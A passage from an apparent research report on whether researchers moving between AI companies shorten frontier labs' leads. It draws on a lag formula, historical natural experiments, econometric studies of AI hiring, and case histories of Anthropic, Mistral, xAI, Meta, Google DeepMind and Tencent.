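The formula also assumes a steady stream of small improvements, so it fails when one method is decisive. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models achieved a gain on some mathematics and science benchmarks equal to that from roughly ten times more training compute. For a leader whose effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a tenfold gain equals ten months of progress. Suppose one of two companies with equal compute finds such a method. If its rival would have worked the method out from papers after nine months but learns it from a recruit after three, that hire shortens the lead by six months. An average rate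 of movement is then of little use for predicting the lead, which depends almost entirely on whether one of the few people who understand the method leaves.

### Relaxing the assumptions

So far the follower has discovered nothing and the leader has learned nothing from it. Suppose instead that the follower finds a share s of all new improvements, and that these take just as long to reach the leader. Each company then lacks whatever the other found in the last T years, and the two shortfalls partly cancel out:

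L = (ln k + (1 − 2s)aT) / (c + a)

If the follower finds a quarter of the improvements, the effect of movement halves, and stopping movement adds only 0.4 months to the lead in the example with papers at two a year. If the follower finds half, stopping movement adds nothing, because the leader loses as much as the follower. Movement can even lengthen the lead if most researchers who change jobs go from followers to the leader.

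The formula also assumes that a method gives everyone the same percentage gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one. They then extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023 and attributed 88 percent of the efficiency gains they could account for since 2012, measured in logarithms, to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. These were the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic, since it covers about five orders of magnitude.

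If the result holds, a follower gains less from a recruit's advice than the leader gained from the same method, and the formula understates the lag. In the extreme case, the whole threefold yearly gain would come from running old, published methods at ever larger scale. Recruits would then have nothing to leak, and the lag would be ln k / c regardless of who changed jobs, or about eight months for a follower with a third of the compute and 17 months for one with a tenth. However, Gundlach and colleagues point out that methods of this kind can look unimpressive in small experiments, so recognising them takes a lot of compute. A recruit who has seen one succeed at large scale can tell the follower which methods to pursue despite unimpressive early results.

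Finally, the follower's compute may grow more slowly than the leader's. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, model a developer whose budget stays flat while the leader's grows exponentially, with both sharing all progress in methods and hardware. On a test with a maximum score, the gap eventually closes because both developers approach full marks. If capability instead rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, as some studies suggest, the gap keeps growing. With the growth rates used above, the flat-budget developer's effective compute grows about 4.5-fold a year and the leader's 15-fold. Its lag therefore lengthens by more than five months every year, even though it learns every method immediately and its test scores may be converging with the leader's.

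### Whether shared knowledge can make up for a tenfold compute gap

Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot make up the difference by copying or hiring. The argument concerns spillovers, the benefits that one company's research brings to others that did not pay for it. A spillover narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, because a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both gain equally.

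Epoch AI sees spillovers in both directions between large and small companies. Large companies read the papers of smaller ones and can study their open models. Some researchers leave OpenAI for companies with less compute, such as Mistral AI in France, but others move the opposite way, and many leave universities for the biggest companies. Pay encourages moves to the larger companies: a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. As a rough guide to the size of spillovers, Epoch AI cites a finding that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 percent, a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent. It concedes that this finding is not directly comparable, and there is no obvious way to convert market value into compute.

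*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes a similar pattern. More efficient methods let a developer with a moderate budget reach a capability it could not afford before (the access effect), while the biggest spender moves further ahead (the performance effect).

The lag formula supports Epoch AI on the main point. If every method leaked the moment the leader found it, a follower with a tenth of the compute would still be ten months behind. Cutting the time a method takes to leak from six months to zero would shorten the follower's lag by only 2.4 months.

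Statistical evidence also suggests that compute matters most to performance at the frontier. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, using their training compute and their scores on a broad multiple-choice exam. Compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. Training compute there had grown about 5,000-fold, while shared progress in methods had made compute only 7.5 times as effective.

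Below the frontier, methods mattered far more. Small developers would have needed 60 times more compute to match Microsoft's models. But Mertens and colleagues count good datasets and stronger "teacher" models as part of a company's secret sauce, so a departing researcher could not take all of this advantage with them. Compute efficiency also varied among models from the same developer, by a factor of 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles, which suggests that hiring from an efficient company does not guarantee an efficient model. The study leaves out reasoning models and relies on outside estimates of compute for some of the largest closed models.

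The main problem with Epoch AI's argument is that followers trail by less than it implies. Chinese models were seven months behind on average from 2023 to 2025, while the formula gives 12.6 months for a follower with a tenth of the compute and a leak time of six months. To trail by only seven months, that follower would need about 3.6 times more effective compute than the formula gives it. Some Chinese developers may have more than a tenth of the leaders' compute. Distillation could also supply much of the difference, since Epoch AI guesses that it narrows the gap severalfold. Epoch AI also estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that followed OpenAI's o1 within months, took about a tenth as much compute to train as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

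The estimates most favourable to followers come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. It estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each level of an index of model scores, the analysis picks out the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them, and fits a line through them. Averaged over levels, with weights the author chose by judgement, the compute needed fell about 60-fold a year. The median across levels was much lower, at 16-fold a year. A follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute and increases it fivefold a year would match the leader's current model in under five months at the 60-fold rate, or a little over six months at the 16-fold rate.

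These rates probably overstate how fast any single follower improves. They track whichever developer was most efficient at the time, and they exclude the compute used to train a teacher model when another model learned from its answers. Epoch AI notes that the approach can produce absurd results, including one of 30,000-fold a year, because it often uses only a handful of models. The rates also combine every way knowledge reaches a follower, so even if 60-fold is right, distillation might explain most of it and hiring very little.

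The disagreement is partly about what it means to keep up. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and a leak time of six months always has about a seventeenth of the leader's effective compute, so it never matches the leader, as Epoch AI says. But because the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the follower stays less than 13 months behind.

Epoch AI also takes the heavy spending on experiments at MiniMax and Zhipu AI as a sign that spillovers are too weak to replace a company's own research. But companies could spend this heavily even if spillovers were strong. Cohen and Levinthal argued that research not only produces new knowledge but also makes a firm better able to use other people's, an ability they called absorptive capacity. A company learning a great deal from its rivals' former staff would still need to run experiments, partly to understand what those people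 were telling it.

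## Econometric studies of what mobile researchers transfer

The lag formula depends on how quickly recruits carry improvements to a rival, and the figure used for this so far is made up. Economists have spent decades trying to measure something similar, mostly in older industries.

The main difficulty for these studies is selection. Suppose a company hires five researchers from the leader and its models soon improve. The recruits may have brought knowledge with them. They may also be unusually able people who would have improved the models regardless of where they had worked before. Or the company may have already been improving, and the researchers joined because they saw that. Companies also recruit for work they have already started. One that hires a specialist in reasoning models has probably decided to build one, and would have made some progress without the hire. In a simple comparison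 of companies that hire with companies that don't, all of this looks like the effect of hiring.

The best way around the problem is a natural experiment, in which an outside event makes people move, or stops them from moving, for reasons unrelated to their employers' performance.

### Scientists driven abroad

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of civil servants "not of Aryan descent", who included university professors. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, studied how the dismissals affected American chemistry. Of 535 chemists at German and Austrian universities, 93 had lost their posts by 1941, and 26 of those later worked in the United States.

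The 535 chemists held American patents in 166 of the US patent office's technology classes. Émigrés to the United States held patents in 60 of these classes. The other 106, where only other German chemists had patented, served as the comparison group. In the émigrés' classes, annual patents by American inventors rose from 149 per class before 1933 to 287 afterwards. In the comparison group they rose only from 218 to 249. After allowing for the age of each field and other differences, Moser and colleagues attributed 75 extra patents per class a year to the émigrés, an increase of 31 percent. They left out the émigrés' own patents, so the figure doesn't simply reflect the émigrés' ability.

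To check whether the émigrés had gone into fields that were about to boom, Moser and colleagues re-estimated the effect using the fields in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when none of them could have been planning an American career. The estimate rose to 71 percent, which suggests that the émigrés had, if anything, ended up in weaker fields. That fits the history, since Britain took in many of the most prominent chemists and American universities were reluctant to accept organic chemists. Both figures may still be too high, because the effects shrink when the analysis accounts for each field's earlier trend, and many of the yearly estimates lose statistical significance.

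The gain grew slowly, peaking in the 1950s and early 1960s. It came from inventors who were new to the émigrés' fields, while established inventors became no more productive. The émigrés' co-inventors became especially active after 1940, and the co-inventors' other collaborators also patented more, as one would expect if knowledge was passing from person to person. Classes with three or more émigré patents gained 130 patents a year, while classes with only one gained about 17, which could have been chance.

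The collapse of the Soviet Union seemed to have the opposite effect. Soviet mathematicians had worked almost cut off from the West for decades and had specialised in different fields. After the collapse, more than 1,000 of them emigrated, 336 to the United States. Americans working on the topics the Soviets favoured were suddenly joined by far more experts than other Americans were. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), scored 29,392 American mathematicians by how closely their earlier papers matched Soviet research.

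The American mathematicians whose fields overlapped most with Soviet ones published less. Going from no correlation with Soviet fields to a perfect one cut a mathematician's output by 0.13 papers a year, or 2.2 papers between 1992 and 2008, when the average American mathematician published 6.8. On a second measure of overlap, the fall in papers was only about a third as large, though citations fell sharply on every measure. The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for the loss, so the total output of American mathematics grew little, if at all.

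Knowledge did pass to the Americans, however. The share of their citations going to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Even the share going to those written before the collapse rose 40 percent above its trend. American organisations had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, so many of these papers had been available in English for years but had attracted little notice. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When he asked a Soviet visitor, he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

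The lag formula understates the effect of hiring if recruits also tell colleagues which papers to read and which to believe, because it treats papers and recruits as separate routes and adds their rates. Stopping movement would then slow both routes. The Soviet case cannot show how large this effect is, because visits, letters and phone calls became easier at the same time as emigration.

Moser and colleagues suggest that the mathematicians were competing for journal space and other resources that could not grow quickly. Jobs were also scarce, and 12 percent of new American mathematics PhDs were unemployed in 1991. In chemistry, newcomers could enter a field without pushing anyone out. AI companies look more like chemistry in that they are growing fast, but they have limited compute for experiments. A recruit's project may therefore displace a colleague's, in which case the company gains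 less than the full value of what the recruit knows.

A lead can also shrink because the leader loses people. Waldinger, who co-wrote the chemistry study, found in separate work that German departments that dismissed scientists suffered large and lasting declines in research output. The colleagues who stayed were about as productive as before. Output fell because the departments hired weaker scientists afterwards, an effect that would take years to reduce a lead.

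### A law that kept inventors in their jobs

A noncompete agreement bars an employee from joining a rival for a set time after leaving, typically one or two years. Marx and Fleming explain in *Non-compete Agreements* that companies want these agreements even when staff have already promised to keep secrets, because a company can easily find out where a former employee works but not whether they are revealing secrets. In a survey of engineers, nearly half said an employer had asked them to sign a noncompete.

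California does not enforce noncompete agreements, and people in its computer industry change jobs often. But California is unusual in many other ways, so this comparison proves little. Michigan offers a better test because it repealed its 1905 ban on noncompetes in March 1985, apparently by accident, as part of an antitrust reform. More than twenty pages of legislative analysis never mention noncompetes, and a local employment lawyer recalled that the change was unintended.

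In a 2008 working paper, *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming followed 98,468 inventors who had patented in Michigan, or in one of ten other states that did not enforce noncompetes, before Michigan began enforcing them. They recorded a move whenever an inventor's next patent belonged to a different employer. After the change, the rate at which Michigan inventors outside the car industry switched employers fell 19.8 percent relative to inventors in the other states. That figure is from the working paper, but the version published in 2009, *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, also found that enforcing noncompetes reduces movement.

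The rate fell further for inventors in narrow specialities and for those whose work built mainly on their own employer's patents. Frontier AI researchers probably resemble the specialists, because someone who specialises in training very large language models has few possible employers, and nearly all of them compete with one another.

The result holds only if the other states are a good guide to what would have happened in Michigan without the reform. Movement in Michigan levelled off in the 1980s, rather than falling, while it kept rising elsewhere. It then jumped in the late 1990s, and the same lawyer attributed the jump to judges growing tired of noncompetes.

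Marx and colleagues measured workers' movement but not the knowledge they took with them. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) comes a little closer to measuring what Michigan lost. After the reform, technical workers there became more likely to switch industry, and those who switched earned less, which suggests that their new employers had less use for their skills. Fewer workers moved into new kinds of jobs.

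The lag formula gives a rough estimate of how a similar fall in movement would affect a lead in AI. In the earlier example, papers deliver improvements at a rate of two a year and recruits at one a year. Cutting the recruits' rate by a fifth raises the average leak time from 4 months to 4.3 and lengthens the lead by three or four days. If the other routes deliver only 0.5 improvements a year, the same cut lengthens the lead by about two weeks.

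If a court strictly enforced a one-year noncompete agreement against a researcher, much of what the researcher knew would be out of date by the time they joined a rival, because a year is longer than most of the leads measured so far. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California, where such agreements are void.

### Following knowledge through patent citations

A patent has to cite the earlier inventions it builds on, so researchers can use citations, unlike patent counts, to trace where knowledge came from. If a company cites a rival's patents more often after hiring one of the rival's engineers, the engineer probably brought some of the rival's knowledge. Ability alone would not explain the increase, because a talented engineer from elsewhere would have no special reason to draw on that rival's work.

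Two well-known studies apply this idea to semiconductors. In 1999 Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut looked at which later patents cited important inventions in the field. Knowledge tended to stay local in some regions, above all Silicon Valley, and the movement of engineers between companies there helped to explain why. In 2003 Jaeyong Song, Almeida and Geraldine Wu studied engineers who had left American companies for foreign ones, to find out when a hire transfers the most knowledge. Transfer was more likely when the engineer's expertise was distant from the new employer's own, when the engineer worked outside the employer's core technologies, and when the employer was less tied to building on its own past work.

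This can be consistent with Cohen and Levinthal's argument that a company needs related knowledge before it can use anyone else's, though the two seem to conflict. A company must know enough to understand a recruit, but it gains little from someone who knows the same things as its existing staff. A move could therefore transfer a great deal to a capable company that lacks one important method, but would transfer little between two companies with nearly identical methods.

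Citations only partly remove the selection problem. A company that has decided to enter a new field may hire an engineer from the leader, but it would have cited the leader's patents anyway. Engineers also cite their own earlier inventions, so some of the extra citations may come from one person continuing the same work while colleagues learn nothing. Self-citation matters less for how long a lead lasts, since the rival gets the method either way.

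These studies would be hard to repeat on frontier AI companies, because the companies keep many of their methods secret and researchers tend to publish less once they move to industry.

### Hiring AI workers

Studies of AI have relied instead on job histories, taken largely from online professional profiles. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 and picked out about 1.2 million AI workers by searching job titles and descriptions for terms such as "machine learning". For each of 3,502 listed American companies, they looked at where its AI recruits of the past five years had come from, and calculated a score they call the AI pool:

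AI pool = Σ pᵢ × (AI staff at employer i / all staff at employer i)

pᵢ is the share of the company's AI recruits who came from employer i. If half the recruits came from an employer where 10 percent of staff work on AI, and half from one where 2 percent do, the pool is 6 percent. Wang and colleagues asked whether companies with a larger pool sold more than others in the same industry with similar capital, materials and staff. They also accounted for the number of AI workers at each company, so the pool should reflect where the recruits came from rather than how many there were.

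A larger pool went with only slightly higher sales. The coefficient was 0.005, so a company with twice the pool sold about 0.35 percent more. When Wang and colleagues controlled for the recruitment of other IT staff, the coefficient fell to 0.002, or about 0.14 percent. They describe AI spillovers as two to three times larger than those from IT, but this is relative to the number of workers involved, and AI workers made up only about 0.2 percent of the workforce. They also cite an earlier study by Tambe and Hitt, in which hiring from companies that invested heavily in IT brought gains worth 20 to 30 percent of what those companies earned from their own investment.

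Wang and colleagues compared each company with others in its industry rather than with itself in earlier years. If a well-run company had always attracted people from AI-intensive employers, its higher sales could therefore be wrongly credited to those recruits. To deal with this, they used the strength of noncompete law in the states the recruits came from, which affects who can move but is outside the hiring company's control. The estimate rose slightly, to 0.007. This method works only if those laws affect sales solely through recruitment, which may not hold. A company that recruits from California, for example, may also benefit from its ties to the region's suppliers, customers and investors. Leaving out companies based in California made little difference, but many of the remaining companies may still recruit there.

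The paper's main claim is that the gains seem to come from recruits who had worked at companies that experiment a lot and have few layers of management. Wang and colleagues argue that people at such companies take on broader roles and learn how AI fits into the rest of the business. If so, recruits from AI developers should be especially valuable, since experiments take up so much of those companies' work.

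The evidence for this claim is weak. When the analysis included both features, only flatness still mattered, and flatness is hard to measure from job titles. Wang and colleagues divided a company's total staff by its number of management levels, which cannot exceed 12. A company with 100,000 employees and 12 levels counts as far flatter than one with 100 employees and three, so the measure may mostly reflect company size. The highest reported value is also exactly 12, the maximum number of levels, which is a strange limit for a ratio of staff to levels.

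Baviskar and colleagues found much larger effects for a more select group. They identified about 2,000 of the most cited AI scientists and traced some 22,000 of their students and postdoctoral researchers who worked in the United States. They report that doubling the number of these trainees a listed company has hired is associated with 6.2 to 13 percent more output from the same capital and staff, though the paper's abstract gives 8 to 13 percent. The 6.2 and 13 percent figures are coefficients from an equation in logarithms, so a literal doubling corresponds to an increase of 4.4 to 9.4 percent.

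Baviskar and colleagues compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting advantage it has. But companies may still hire these graduates when they are already improving. Controlling for capital and staff numbers reduced the coefficient from 0.279 to 0.108, so most of the raw association came from growing companies hiring more of everyone. Better management or a promising new product could explain some of what remains. The researchers acknowledge that companies expecting gains may recruit elite talent in advance, and they do not offer their results as "definitive causal claims".

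Baviskar and colleagues' strongest test of cause and effect follows companies before and after their first AI patent, so it bears on whether inventing raises productivity, and only indirectly on hiring. The study also cannot separate what the graduates learned from how able they were, because famous scientists can choose among the best applicants. A comparison with equally able students of less famous supervisors would help. Because the graduates came from universities, even a true effect would show the value of elite training, not of a rival's secrets. Baviskar and colleagues mention an earlier study of ordinary AI recruitment that found no statistically significant effect on productivity growth.

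In the most recent study, *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) mapped the whole labour market rather than counting recruits. They used about 535 million job records to chart moves between listed companies from 2010 to 2022, and ranked the companies with PageRank, a method first used for web pages. A company scores highly if it attracts people from companies that themselves score highly.

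A company whose score rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between companies, was worth 2.3 percent more the following year, after allowing for the size of its AI workforce. Li and colleagues also matched 136 companies that had jumped up the ranking with similar companies that had not. The two groups had followed similar paths before the jump, but afterward the companies that jumped were worth about 10 percent more. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent range from under 1 percent to about 21 percent. There was no clear gain in earnings.

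Market value is a poor measure of transferred knowledge because good news about a company, such as an exciting project, may attract both investors and job applicants in the same year. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that their financial outcomes do not directly capture knowledge transfer.

They also found that the companies at the centre of the AI labour market change often. In the United States, about 73 percent of the most central tenth of companies stayed in that group from one year to the next, compared with 91 percent in the market for other workers. Being a preferred employer seems to be a less secure advantage in AI than in other fields, although AI recruits became more concentrated in a few companies over the same period.

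### From years to months

None of these studies tracks how long a method takes to move from one frontier AI company to another. They measure patents, papers, sales or market value, usually year by year. Annual figures might look the same whether a rival learned a method in three months or nine.

The AI studies also leave out most of the relevant people. All three cover only hiring by publicly listed companies, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic throughout the years studied. The typical AI worker in the job records works at a bank, retailer or technology company and has a profile that mentions machine learning. Very few have trained a frontier model. Even if a handful of hires each saved a rival six months, the average effect on sales across thousands of companies could still be 0.14 percent, because so few hires would hardly change it.

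The older natural experiments still suggest that, in AI too, researchers who move bring knowledge that others then use, even when much of it was already in print. But the process that Moser and colleagues measured, in which people new to the field learn from the émigrés and then spread what they know, took decades, and little of it could happen within a seven-month lead. In that time, a recruit can apply a known method directly or stop colleagues from wasting compute on one that fails. Moser and colleagues deliberately excluded the émigrés' own work from their count, so their estimate provides almost no evidence about this faster effect.

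Selection may also be a smaller problem for estimating how long a lead lasts than for estimating the value of the knowledge a researcher brings. A rival that hires an exceptional researcher catches up sooner whether the researcher contributes talent or knowledge of the leader's experiments. The distinction matters for policy because a rule that protects secrets would stop only the transfer of that knowledge. To estimate how soon the rival would have caught up without the hire, a study would need records of when particular methods reached several rivals, only some of which had recruited from the company that discovered them.

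## Case evidence from moves between rival AI companies

Nobody has published such records for frontier AI companies. The nearest substitute is the companies' histories, which show when a group of researchers moved to another company and when that company then produced a competitive model.

### Companies founded by people from leading laboratories

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and started the company in early 2021. They included Dario Amodei, previously OpenAI's vice-president of research, and several of the people behind GPT-3, OpenAI's best model at the time. Anthropic didn't release a model that beat GPT-4 on most published tests until Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, three years after the company started, but the team had probably caught up long before. In a March 2023 statement about safety, Anthropic said it had trained Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for research,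 and was releasing it now that the gap with the public state of the art was smaller. This implies that Claude was ahead of anything the public could use about 15 months after the company started. It may not have been ahead of OpenAI, which finished training GPT-4 in August 2022.

Mistral AI started in Paris in April 2023. Arthur Mensch came from Google DeepMind, while Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta, where they had worked on its LLaMA language models. Ten months later the company released Mistral Large and ranked it second only to GPT-4, then nearly a year old, among models sold through an online service. Much of what the founders knew had also been published. Mensch, for example, had co-written DeepMind's 2022 paper on how to balance model size against training data. Gundlach and colleagues credit that balancing method and one other change with most of the efficiency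 gains they could explain.

Elon Musk started xAI in March 2023 with researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and elsewhere. Its first model, Grok-1, came out that November. According to xAI, it beat GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4. The company then built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips, soon doubled the number, and used it to train Grok 3, which outscored GPT-4o on the tests xAI published in February 2025. Most of the founding researchers worked at xAI throughout, so the improvement from Grok-1 to Grok 3 probably came more from compute than from what they had learned at their old employers.

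The table uses the companies' own announcements of funding, rounded.

| Company | Founded | Model near the frontier | Time taken | Money raised or pledged by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | early 2021 | Claude, trained spring 2022 but unreleased | about 15 months | $700 million |
| Anthropic | early 2021 | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | about 3 years | over $6 billion |
| Mistral | April 2023 | Mistral Large, February 2024 | 10 months | €490 million |
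| xAI | March 2023 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 23 months | $12 billion |

Mistral was the fastest and spent the least, but it was aiming at an older target and has not stayed close to the leaders. Anthropic has stayed close, with far more money. All three companies had founders who had already trained large models elsewhere, so there is no comparison with a new company that lacked such people.

### Meta's hiring drive

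Meta had plenty of compute when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and reviewers widely panned the model. That makes its recruitment drive a useful test of what new hires add to a company that already has chips.

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta offered researchers at rival companies packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). In a memo to staff on 30 June, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, named 11 recruits, seven of them from OpenAI. One of the seven, Shengjia Zhao, became the unit's chief scientist in July.

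The unit's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026, about ten months after the Scale deal. On Meta's own tests, it came close to the best models but did not match them overall. It scored 89.5 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions, compared with 94.3 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but came first on a difficult health benchmark. On Epoch AI's index, it was within a point of GPT-5.3 Codex, which was then two months old.

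The recruits cannot have built Muse Spark from memory alone. Those who left OpenAI in June 2025 may have known about GPT-5, which came out that August. But Muse Spark scored at least five points higher than GPT-5 on the same index, or about four months of progress at the usual pace. Meta must have found the later improvements itself, or learned them from papers or from people who joined later. The recruits' skill probably helped Meta more over those ten months than any secret they brought.

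Meta also reported that it could now match the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. If methods improve threefold a year, a tenfold gain would take about 25 months, and Meta achieved it in roughly 12. If they improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, Meta only kept pace with the field. Llama 4 was also a weak starting point, so some of the gain may have come from correcting mistakes.

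Besides hiring researchers, Meta rebuilt its training software and data preparation and committed hundreds of billions of dollars to AI infrastructure. Rivals' methods had also become easier to find. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a paper describing how to train a reasoning model, but Meta's first reasoning model, Muse Spark, came 15 months later. Meta evidently needed more than the paper, though it is unclear from the company's history whether it needed new people or better management.

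Later results were mixed. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Muse Spark 1.1 still trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models on a coding benchmark. In September Muse Spark 1.3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind two Claude models (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2026). In October Meta released the Muse Wonder series, trained at its large new Prometheus data centre. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) described the previous 14 months as a journey from rebuilding its systems to "pushing the frontier".

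Outside tests don't quite support that. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in late October so that 60 percent of it used private tests or hidden answers, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 and GPT-6 Astra had 57. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) lists Muse Wonder at 44, two points below the best model from Moonshot AI in China. (That score is for the standard version, not Muse Wonder Full, which Meta offers to subscribers of its coding tool.) Meta may look further behind because the leaders had released new models since September, or because private tests are harder to prepare for. The hiring drive seems to have made Meta competitive again without giving it a lead.

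### Researchers move towards the leader

The best-known moves of 2026 went the other way, from Google, which was falling behind, to companies ahead of it. Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on the Gemini models, left for OpenAI in June. Within days John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him.

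These departures cannot explain why Google had fallen behind. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (Kahn, 2026) pointed out at the time that Google's best models were already often outside the top five on public rankings. Some of the researchers may have left partly for that reason. It is also unclear whether they took much that their new employers needed. Jumper's best-known work is on proteins, and Anthropic wants to do more in biology, so hiring him may matter a good deal there but barely affect who has the best language model.

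Shazeer's earlier move is more informative. In 2024 Google brought Shazeer back from Character.AI, a chatbot company, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. About 15 months later, in November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro set a new high on Epoch's index. Character.AI was not at the frontier, so Shazeer could not have brought Google recent secrets from a leading lab. If the hire helped, it was through Shazeer's ability and long experience, including work on the original transformer. Google already had the compute and thousands of other researchers, so it is unclear how much of its recovery was due to one person.

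Data on ordinary researchers show movement in the same direction. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from the data company Zeki, which tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired three. Google DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to two in the third quarter of 2026. Of the people who left DeepMind in the last 12 months of the data, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

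Almost two fifths of the people who left DeepMind went to the two companies that held the top five places on the Artificial Analysis index that October. The lag formula predicts that movement could lengthen a lead in this situation. The selection problem also applies to these case studies, since researchers may join a company because it is already ahead.

Thinking Machines Lab shows how quickly a team can break up. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched it in early 2025 and raised about $2 billion. Its first product, released that October, was a service for adapting other developers' open-weight models. By July 2026, four co-founders had left within a year, most recently Lilian Weng, who was reportedly rejoining OpenAI to work on AI that helps build better AI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Another co-founder, Barret Zoph, returned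 to OpenAI in early 2026 to run sales to businesses and had left again by June. He had previously been in charge of improving OpenAI's models after their initial training, so even researchers who move between rivals don't always use their technical knowledge in the new job.

News reports cover only a tiny sample of moves. Keenable's *57 researchers changed frontier labs since 2025* (2026) is an automatically compiled list and includes a warning that its extraction may contain errors. Even without errors, such a list would omit most job changes among the people Zeki tracks, and a little-known engineer may know more about last month's training run than a famous scientist does.

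### From ByteDance to Tencent

In about a year, nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed team, which builds its main AI models. Roughly 30 joined Tencent, a smaller number went to Alibaba, and others started companies, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). The Tencent recruits worked on computing infrastructure, data and image models. They included Feng Jiashi, who had led Seed's research on visual models and now heads a similar team at Tencent.

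Thirty people is an unusually large number for Tencent to have hired from one rival, and together they would have known more of the work than a single recruit could. Yet the highest-scoring Chinese open-weight models in late October came from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, which suggests that hiring alone does not close gaps quickly. Tencent had merged two model units in July under Yao Shunyu, who once worked at OpenAI, and by November its chief research scientist had resigned after less than nine months. The new arrivals may not have had time to finish a model.

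A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews says Moonshot and DeepSeek have been much better at keeping their staff. Stable teams may build better models because they don't have to keep explaining old decisions to newcomers. But people also tend to stay at companies that are doing well, so this comparison is no more conclusive than the one between Anthropic and Google.

### What the companies that caught up had

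Anthropic, xAI and Meta all reached or approached the frontier after taking on experienced people, and all had or soon obtained very large amounts of compute. Before its hiring drive, Meta had the compute but no competitive model. In 2023, xAI had the people but much less compute, and its model could beat GPT-3.5 but not the best models. These two cases are the best evidence that a follower needs both experienced people and compute.

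A follower with experienced researchers and ample compute can still fail to catch up. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a well-funded developer, including two founders who had worked at DeepMind. The group's first large language model trained entirely at Microsoft, MAI-1-preview, appeared 17 months later and ranked about 13th in a public comparison based on users' votes. Mustafa Suleyman, who led the group, later said that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had limited the size of the models it could train. If so, the result was partly due to a limit on the compute the group could use.

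How long these companies took matters as much as whether they succeeded. Mistral was the fastest, at ten months, and Meta took about as long to release its first model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually match each other within four months, so knowledge that a founder brought in the first week would have been out of date by the time the company had trained a competitive model. These cases show that hiring can bring a new or failing company into the race. They are weak evidence of how much a hire shortens a lead between two companies already in it. The companies that would know, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, don't disclose which of their methods came from recruits.

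### Pay, secrecy and notice periods

AI companies try to keep researchers, limit what they know, or delay their next job. Google has given some DeepMind researchers stock options they can cash in early, to stop rivals from hiring them away. Kahn thinks Shazeer and Jumper probably received these options, but both left. Chinese start-ups have responded to a rival's offers of triple pay by raising packages for core engineers to about 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) a year. Paying people to stay is harder when every rival can afford to bid, and many researchers also care about access to compute and choosing their own projects.

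Some companies also limit what each employee knows, so that people who leave take less knowledge with them. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive projects, and that staff working on o1 could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues cleared for it. This must slow the company's research somewhat, because people can't help with problems they don't know about.

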